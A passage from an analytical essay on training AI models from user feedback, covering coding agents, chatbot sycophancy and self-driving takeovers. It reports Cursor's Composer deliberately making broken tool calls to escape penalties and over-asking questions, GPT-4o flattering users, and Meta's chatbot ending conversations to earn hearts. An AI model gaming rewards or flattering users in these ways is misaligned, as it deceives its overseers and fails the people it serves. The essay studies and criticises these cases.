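All three changes are in the right direction, and comparing users over the same period is much better than comparing this month with last month. But Cursor doesn't give baselines or margins of error. The largest gain is in speed, the easiest of the three to measure.

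Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. In the first, Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, for instance when trying to read a file. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty because the example is discarded. The broken calls in effect kept some of Composer's failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

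In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

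Cursor argues that this kind of cheating is more likely when a model trains on a live product, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain, which alerts the developer to each attempted hack.

The argument is persuasive for failures that users notice. Someone who asks for a new login page and gets a fourth clarifying question will be annoyed, and the annoyance will show up somewhere. But in this case the reward based on users' reactions had encouraged the questions, and it didn't correct itself. Cursor's staff found the problem by watching a different metric.

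The argument fails for errors that users don't notice. Suppose Composer can write a database query in two ways. Both return the right results, but one lets an attacker insert commands through a search box. A user who tries the search box with ordinary words will see no problem with either version and send no complaint. If the unsafe version is slightly shorter, and users therefore keep it 82% of the time and the safe version 80%, the unsafe code will score better on both persistence and latency. Data from more users would only make that preference more certain.

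Heule and Katz regard a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job. That may be true on average, but users who haven't read the code move on too, so this is another case of treating silence as approval. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour, and many bugs take longer to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks, with less frequent feedback on more complete results. That should help with bugs that stop the finished program from working, but not with flaws that stay hidden in a program that runs.

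### Training on what programmers write

A developer can also train on the code that programmers end up with. GitHub first tried this when it trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, using the company's own pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub attributes this to the fact that pull requests show only the final state of the code. They omit the order of the edits, the attempts that programmers abandoned, and nearly all the moments when the right choice was to make no edit.

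GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and found that a small set of high-quality sessions worked better than a larger, less selective one. For later reinforcement learning, it had a large reasoning model grade each suggestion against written criteria, which engineers revised as they discovered new kinds of unhelpful edits. In this account, GitHub used customers' reactions mainly at the end, when it tested promising models on a small share of real requests before deciding which to release. Over the summer of 2025, nearly thirty candidates failed to beat the existing model. Because GitHub chose the winner of so many trials partly by acceptance rate, it was still optimizing for acceptance, though much more slowly than Cursor.

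Tencent's method trains directly on customers' finished code. As Dong, Liang and colleagues describe in *Echo* (2026), the editor saves the code just before and after the cursor when it requests a suggestion. When the programmer moves on to another part of the program, whatever is now between those two blocks becomes the right answer. Another language model trims this to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and further checks remove invalid code and passwords. Echo avoids part of GitHub's problem with pull requests because it keeps the half-written program as it was at the moment of the request.

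Dong and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 such examples. Over five months of improvements to the method, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among programmers at Tencent Cloud and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside customers, so the model had learned more than one company's habits.

The share of code that came from the assistant rose from 35.2% to 38.3% at Tencent Cloud, much less than the acceptance rate did. If the number and length of suggestions and the amount of code programmers wrote by hand had stayed the same, the share should have reached about 43%. Fewer or shorter suggestions therefore probably explain part of the higher acceptance rate. This would fit the training, which included examples where the right answer was to suggest nothing and kept the other answers short enough to check in seconds.

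Echo's evaluation doesn't measure whether the code was correct. Dong and colleagues set standard coding tests aside because they don't reflect how messy real work is, which is a fair complaint. They describe acceptance as a measure that can't be gamed, but the experiment on short suggestions is evidence against that. They also assume that programmers turn flawed suggestions into verified solutions because they are responsible for the result. If a programmer accepts a line with a subtle bug, Echo's method treats the bug as part of the right answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the final code may be a temporary compromise and not the best solution. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that programmers overlook, so the assumption that programmers verify the code will become harder to defend.

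### Acceptance and productivity

Early research on Copilot supported using the acceptance rate. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared usage data with programmers' survey answers. Acceptance tracked reported productivity better than how much of the accepted code persisted, which surprised the paper's authors. They suggest that a rough draft to tinker with can be more useful than a correct but obvious line.

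However, people are poor judges of whether a tool makes them faster. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues timed 243 programmers, mostly students, on short tasks with different models or without AI. Those without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |
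| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |

Programmers accepted suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama model almost twice as often as those from the larger one, but the larger one appears to have saved them time and the smaller one didn't. They also rated the larger model as less helpful, partly because its suggestions often seemed to ignore the surrounding code. Acceptance matched their impressions of the tool better than it matched the time it saved. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama stayed in the code more often over the next minute than those from the smaller CodeLlama, so in this case persistence indicated time saved better than acceptance did.

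These results are far from conclusive. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, chance could explain the gap between 9% and 5%, and the times combine people who used suggestions with people who used a chat window. The models are also very old. But the two studies are easy to reconcile, because the Copilot research measured how productive people felt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a more striking mismatch, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up.

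### What survival measures

Survival seems a more demanding test than acceptance, because the code has to stay in place after users have had time to reconsider. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. About 59% of the code that agents wrote made it into a commit (a saved version of the project). Users chose to leave out most of the rest. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports a figure of 44% for an earlier release of the same dataset. The rise could reflect better agents or a different mix of users.

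Baumann and colleagues divide sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. They call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of that code. They also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness, before and after each commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that survived | New weaknesses per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | — | 0.12 |
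| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Agents' code survived most often in the sessions that introduced the most security weaknesses. A developer who used survival as a reward would therefore treat the least secure sessions as the best training examples. Vibe coding may attract different projects and less experienced programmers, so the table doesn't prove that a lack of checking caused the weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival could come from better-targeted code or from less scrutiny.

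In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted or objected on half of all turns, and about as often in vibe coding as in other sessions. The agent asked for clarification on only about 3% of turns. It seems that people object readily when an agent does something other than what they asked, which they can see from its behavior, while a weakness in the code is visible only to someone who reads it carefully.

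Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source projects for up to a year after it was merged. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human lines, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' code. A count of surviving lines would have missed this difference, because a security fix and a change of wording would count equally.

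Even the comparison of survival rates can depend on how researchers analyze the data. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly every method. For Devin, which works by itself, the result depended on the method. When they treated every line as independent, people modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When they accounted for the fact that one decision can delete thousands of lines from a project, this was true in only 3 of the 22. They also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective changes on their own data, and the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

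A company that reports a Keep Rate similarly has to decide how long to wait before measuring, whether renaming a variable counts as a change, and whether a user who deletes one large file should count as much as a thousand users who each delete a line.

### How closely developers check agents' work

Acceptance and survival are useful signals only to the extent that people review the code carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the volume of code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

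Agents also ask permission to do things that may leave no trace in the code, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that chance could explain. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Respondents were describing their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. If anything, they probably exaggerated how careful they are.

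Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

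The 13.6% is a direct estimate of the share of errors that users catch, but I have two large reservations about it. First, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Second, Anthropic published the study to support replacing most permission prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Data from real use suggest that attention depends on what people have to judge. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are presumably safe, which partly explains the high approval rate. Still, approvals carry little information. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous and that users catch them at the testers' rate. Users would then reject 30 commands, including only one or two of the dangerous ones, and approve 970, including the other eight or nine.

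Users can approve more actions without looking and still pay as much attention overall. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions found that experienced users let Claude Code proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned where trouble is likely and saved their attention for it. We can't tell from the usage figures whether they interrupted at the right moments.

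Public projects record who reviewed each pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects. Among those with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 7,625, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. Humans therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests. The share that a human looked at must be higher, since people can read code without commenting. When humans do review agents' code, they seem to put more effort into it than into reviewing human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human code.

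Skipping review may increase the maintenance that agents' code needs. Xia and Miller found that for every additional 10% of a project's changes accepted without review, its agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so the lack of review may not explain the whole increase.

The amount of code to check is also growing. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled during 2026 and that the median pull request more than doubled in size. Among its most engaged users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was still running. They are in roughly the same position as the participants in the 1993 cockpit experiment, who missed failures when they had other tasks to do.

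Companies are responding by asking users for fewer decisions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier is as much better than tired users as Anthropic's test suggests, this should prevent some serious accidents. But the log now usually contains another model's decision on each command instead of a user's approval, however hasty, and a developer who trained on those decisions would no longer be learning from users.

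## Reports from chatbot developers who trained on user reactions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job can't test the answer the way a programmer can run an agent's code, so their thumbs-up may reflect little more than how the answer felt at the time. Developers have used these reactions anyway. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early system built on data from Chai, a chatbot app. The developers trained a reward model, which predicts how good an output is, on records such as star ratings and requests for a new reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score.

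OpenAI and Meta have since described what can happen when developers use such reactions to train the chatbot itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

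OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal gives the candid reply 4 and the flattering one 9.

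| Weight on primary signal | Weight on ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The primary signal still prefers candor in the second row, but it no longer decides the outcome.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and that explanation doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. Memory may also have made sycophancy worse in some cases. The company hasn't published a comparison between the released model and one trained the same way but without the ratings.

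OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests counted thumbs ratings, as the training had. If people rate flattery highly, training on ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts ratings then scores the result as an improvement.

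Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said users in the A/B tests preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI's account, its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the warning sounds much clearer in the employees' version.

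Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, a more definite diagnosis than OpenAI published. But according to the same article, the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, which the reward added in April can't explain. Ratings may still have contributed, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, but the published accounts don't establish how much they did.

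Users approved of the model in tests but complained within a day of its release. One possible reason is that each rating covered a single reply. A user may enjoy the first compliment but realize by the tenth that the chatbot compliments everyone. OpenAI first gave a similar explanation, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained publicly may also have differed from the average tester.

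OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block future releases even when A/B tests look good. It also wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This seems right, because a person who clicks thumbs-up under a compliment has judged one reply and has no say in how heavily that click should be weighed against accuracy.

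### An experiment with hearts

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts, a reaction users can add to a reply.

Users give hearts to about one reply in 1,000. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Every reply without a heart was a negative example, so silence counted as disapproval, whereas some of the driving and coding systems count it as approval. Across ten earlier chatbot models, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in how often users gave hearts.

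Each of the three new versions then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight produced 28% more hearts, or 28 more per 100,000 replies, but the average helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the safety score also fell. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences. Its scale is arbitrary, so the replies weren't necessarily 16% less helpful. Still, the drop in helpfulness is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the 28% gain.

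The chatbot version trained with the most weight on heart reactions began ending conversations for no reason, a case of reward hacking. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

Training on the reward model's predictions made farewells about four times as common. The reward model's excellent record on earlier chatbots had not revealed this problem, because those chatbots had not been rewarded for unnecessary goodbyes. A reward model that wrongly gave higher scores for farewells could still rank them correctly.

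The smaller gain in hearts is less certain than the larger one. Han and colleagues give it a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%, but they calculated this as if every prompt were independent. The true interval is probably wider, because they assigned whole users to each version, and one user who gives hearts freely can add many to the count.

Training on hearts also made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This is good evidence that reactions can teach a chatbot to sound warmer, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the reported measurements don't include how often the chatbot endorsed something false. The reward model penalized some appropriate refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the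 training data and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

### Four biases in users' reactions

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict five user reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and another message within 10 minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for another message generally matched trained annotators' judgments of which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues judged users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

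**Delayed feedback.** Suppose someone asks for help planning a trip, and the chatbot asks about their budget before producing an itinerary. Users often give the itinerary a thumbs-up but leave the question unrated, even if the question made the itinerary useful. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, because its reward made asking questions safer than editing code. So rewards based on what users do can produce too many questions or too few, depending on which points in the conversation the developer counts toward the reward.

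People tend to click thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model then attributes the high ratings to these pleasantries instead of to what came before them. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. It may partly explain that sycophancy, but OpenAI doesn't mention it, and wishing users good night is very different from endorsing their bad business ideas.

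The share of positive ratings varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose it is 90% for the first and 60% for the second. A reward model can then predict ratings fairly well from the type of conversation alone. But it would give two replies to the same romantic message about 90% each, so its scores wouldn't show which reply is better. It might even give a higher score to a reply that turns a request for a picture into a flirtation.

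A user praises a poem, then asks for a shorter version and gets a bad one. The reward model has learned to recognize happy users, which is easier than recognizing good replies, so it predicts a good rating for the bad version based on the earlier praise.

The last two biases matter in training because the reward model has to identify the best of several replies to the same person. They would do little harm if the developer only wanted to forecast the average rating. Weighting the ratings to represent all users, as the statistical corrections for missing ratings do, wouldn't remove these biases, because even a complete set of ratings could reward farewells or reflect an earlier reply.

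Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of any of the four biases. Han and colleagues' experiment supports the second, using hearts instead of thumbs. It also gives some indirect support to the first, since replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions, though these were mostly closing offers of further help.

Some bad habits have causes other than the reward. In another of Meta's experiments, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it couldn't favor them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The increase came from the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, not from the ratings.

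### Why Meta relied on annotators

Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. Nie and colleagues explain that user reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons. For example, they could discard pairs in which one reply was much longer, so that the reward model didn't learn to equate length with quality. They could also ask annotators to judge the clarifying question itself, which users tend to leave unrated.

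The annotators' labels were also somewhat noisy. In a test where three people judged each pair, the trained reward models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, and with unanimous verdicts 71% to 73% of the time. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* analyzed existing data in which people compared replies, and found that they were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

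Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions in a more limited method called rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to a real prompt, the reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation were used in the ranking. A faulty prediction does less damage here because it only affects which of the existing replies is selected. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps adjusting to the reward and can drift toward replies it would rarely have written before, such as a goodbye to someone typing gibberish. But Meta rebuilt the set of examples for each new version, so a bias could still accumulate slowly.

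The failure of version 12 (V12) also influenced this decision. Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. V12's win rate was 70.7% with the reward model trained on public users' conversations, but only 43.7% with the one trained on internal conversations. When Meta tested V12 on the public, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%.

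Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted, meaning it had learned to score well on one particular reward model without getting better for people in general. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for about 60%, with a ceiling of 65% (given as 70% elsewhere in the paper). Watching for the gap is sensible, but the exact ceiling is based largely on one bad release.

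V12 is also poor evidence against thumbs ratings in particular. Annotators' preferences were the main reward throughout, and the paper doesn't isolate how much users' reactions contributed to the failure. V12 used far more emojis than most other versions, and Meta responded partly by changing its instructions to annotators. The case does show that a developer can optimize too hard for a reward built mainly from the judgments of paid, trained people.

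### Engagement and the user's interest

Meta wanted these characters to be engaging, and seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in its own week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, roughly how regularly people used the product, and 19.4% in depth, the total amount of use among people who used it at all. The paper doesn't say whether depth counts minutes, messages or something else.

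A product can raise depth by driving people away. Suppose 50 people send 2 messages a week and another 50 send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version annoys the first group and they all leave, the average rises to 20, an increase of 82%. Breadth would fall, so reporting both measures is a useful safeguard.

These gains did not all come from training on users' reactions. Annotators supplied the main reward, and some of the growth came from new features, such as letting characters create pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%. The clearest result about user data is that newer prompts worked better. A model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth than one trained on prompts from older versions, which supports the general preference for on-policy data.

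Some of the changes that made the characters more engaging were probably good for users. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and later versions refused far fewer harmless requests. But people also spend more time with a product when they use it compulsively or when it keeps getting things wrong. If a user corrects the chatbot within 10 minutes by writing "no, that's not what I asked", Meta's continuation signal counts the chatbot's reply as a success.

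A week is also too short to reveal most harms of heavy use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use was the cause, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it makes increased use a poor sign that a person is better off.

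Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) found a similar problem with thumbs ratings for Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, such as by confirming a delusion or dictating the user's every message in a romance. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion.

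The topic might explain part of the difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had this potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, and people may give a thumbs-up more readily when they discuss their personal lives. The language model's labels were also only roughly accurate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels.

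Sharma and colleagues describe users who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. They later told Claude that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. A user who gives such a draft a thumbs-up may regret sending it an hour later, but the thumbs-up stays in the log, and few users will go back to change it.

Average ratings would probably not expose this. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort beliefs. Even if all of those users clicked thumbs-down, overall approval would hardly change, and findings by Sharma and colleagues suggest that many would click thumbs-up instead.

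### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining the change, and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It also said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but that OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These aims can conflict, since someone who has solved their problem may have no reason to come back the next day.

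A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) argued that warmth and sycophancy are different behaviors and that OpenAI can train and test them independently. That is plausible if the company has a good separate test for sycophancy. Thumbs ratings can't provide one, because users click the same button whether they like a reply for being friendly or for agreeing with them.

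OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep using ratings. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the earlier gain in daily users a "wow" bump. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write that the signals include one-click ratings, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

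Most of what outsiders know about this kind of training comes from the companies, which decide what to publish. OpenAI explained the April update after millions of people had seen it go wrong, and it would have been under less pressure to explain a failure that nobody outside had noticed. The published cases therefore show that training on reactions sometimes goes wrong and suggest how, but they don't show how often. Companies' reports of their own failures, such as V12 and the goodbyes, deserve more trust than their reports of success, because companies had little to gain by inventing the failures. Meta's engagement figures are harder to use when the paper doesn't define the unit, and Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart of predicted and actual hearts.

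Employees' statements to reporters provide some check on OpenAI's account, but they can't replace the missing experiment. Altman's "better use" could mean giving ratings more weight or correcting for the biases Meta found, and the memo as reported doesn't specify which.

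## Training experiments that test whether corrections improve models

Apart from Meta's test of hearts, the companies' accounts mostly describe products in which several things changed at once. In a training experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of the corrections by training copies of one model in different ways and giving them all the same test. Most such experiments simulate the users, the test conditions or both, which makes them less realistic.

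### Moving a late correction earlier

When a driver takes over and brakes at the last second for a pedestrian, the recording gives the car an example of late braking. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from such takeovers what the car should have done a few seconds earlier. They used recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, which saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 segments. Some of the supervisors were ordinary drivers, and others were safety testers, who probably watched the road more closely than a customer would.

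Ten times a second, the driving model in these cars proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest. The simplest way to train it is to make it copy the path the car took. But a path that starts two seconds before the driver takes over contains two seconds of the car's mistake and then four seconds of the driver's correction, so a model that copies it learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

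Ren and colleagues build a better path to copy in five steps.

1. Start the driver's recorded movement sooner, by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. If the driver swerved two seconds from now, the version shifted by 1.5 seconds swerves in half a second.
2. Add the model's own 32 paths and three randomly stretched or compressed versions of each. These give the method something else to choose when the driver had no need to intervene, or when the shifted path would leave the road, as it does in two of the paper's four illustrated examples.
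3. Rate all the candidates with a separate scoring model. It learns mainly from ordinary driving, and from human driving after takeovers, which paths resemble good driving. From the six seconds before each takeover, it learns to rate the recorded path lower than the alternatives.
4. Within those six seconds, replace the recorded path if the best candidate beats it by a set margin. This changes about a third of the paths in that window and none outside it.
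5. Retrain the part of the driving model that plans and selects paths.

The team tested the result by reconstructing scenes from other takeovers and running each model through them in simulation. The table gives the number of scenes each model passed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model | Trained on recorded paths | Trained on revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
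| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Copying the recorded paths helped overall, so even badly timed takeovers contain useful information. When another vehicle cut in, though, it did slightly worse than no training. The difference was five scenes, which could be chance, but it would also fit if models trained on late corrections learn to react late. The revised paths did best in every row.

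The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. When the team used one or three shifted versions of each correction instead of five, the success rate was 75% to 76%, no better than plain copying. Without the random variations of the model's paths, it was 73%. The paper gives one figure per setting, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if the team trained the models again. The team also compared the settings on the same scenes it used to measure the 81.60% result. If it chose the final settings from that comparison, that figure is somewhat optimistic.

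In the simulation, other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so they don't make room for it or react when it brakes. The checks the paper names cover collisions and invalid paths, but not needless braking. Every scene began as a takeover, so the test can't show whether the model got better or worse at avoiding errors that drivers miss.

### Deciding which takeovers to discard

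Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to an error. Ren and colleagues keep those takeovers and rely on the scoring model to keep good paths unchanged. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard any takeover for which their method finds no cause.

Their method looks for surprising behavior by other road users. A prediction model, trained on the driving system's past experience, estimates where each nearby person or vehicle might go next. The method then works backward from the takeover to the first moment when one of them moved to a position to which the model had assigned a probability below 0.01%. For example, a pedestrian who would normally have yielded might speed up instead. The driving system then trains in a simulator on variations of the scene built around that moment. If the method finds no such moment, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

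The test used 2,400 frames of normal driving, in which nobody had taken over, to represent casual takeovers. The method correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them, and in 99.7% when it ignored everything more than 20 meters away. This shows that the method seldom raises a false alarm in uneventful traffic, but not that it can distinguish a nervous driver from one who was right to intervene.

The definition of a cause is also narrow. If the car gets into the wrong lane for a right turn while everyone around it drives normally, the method finds no cause. Navigation problems were the largest category in Ren and colleagues' recordings, at 35.8%. Zhou and colleagues also count it as a success that their method dropped 94.7% of 600 simulated frames in which the car had failed to detect garbage on the road. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is only to retrain the part of the system that chooses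 maneuvers. But failing to detect obstacles is a serious fault, so a developer should pass those cases to the perception engineers.

The method worked well in simulation for the takeovers it keeps. After training on fewer than 5% of the cases, the system passed 82% of scenes in which somebody rushed across the road and 81% of those in which a car cut in. A system that trained by replaying the recordings passed 55% and 58%. Training from the moment of the takeover produced almost no improvement, because the car had already made its mistake by then. Starting from a random moment made the car drive too cautiously. It collided in only 12% of the scenes with someone crossing, but got stuck in 39%. Even the full method, which had no collisions in those scenes, got stuck in 18%.

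Both teams therefore found that the useful training data comes from the seconds before the takeover, and both had to guess what the driver would have wanted then. Someone who supervises a robot during training can reduce the guesswork by intervening early and often. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, a legged robot and a wheeled one learned within 15 minutes to avoid collisions or follow a person. The method assumes the supervisor approves of whatever the robot does without intervention, which is reasonable when one person is watching one robot for 15 minutes.

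### Learning from edits and replies

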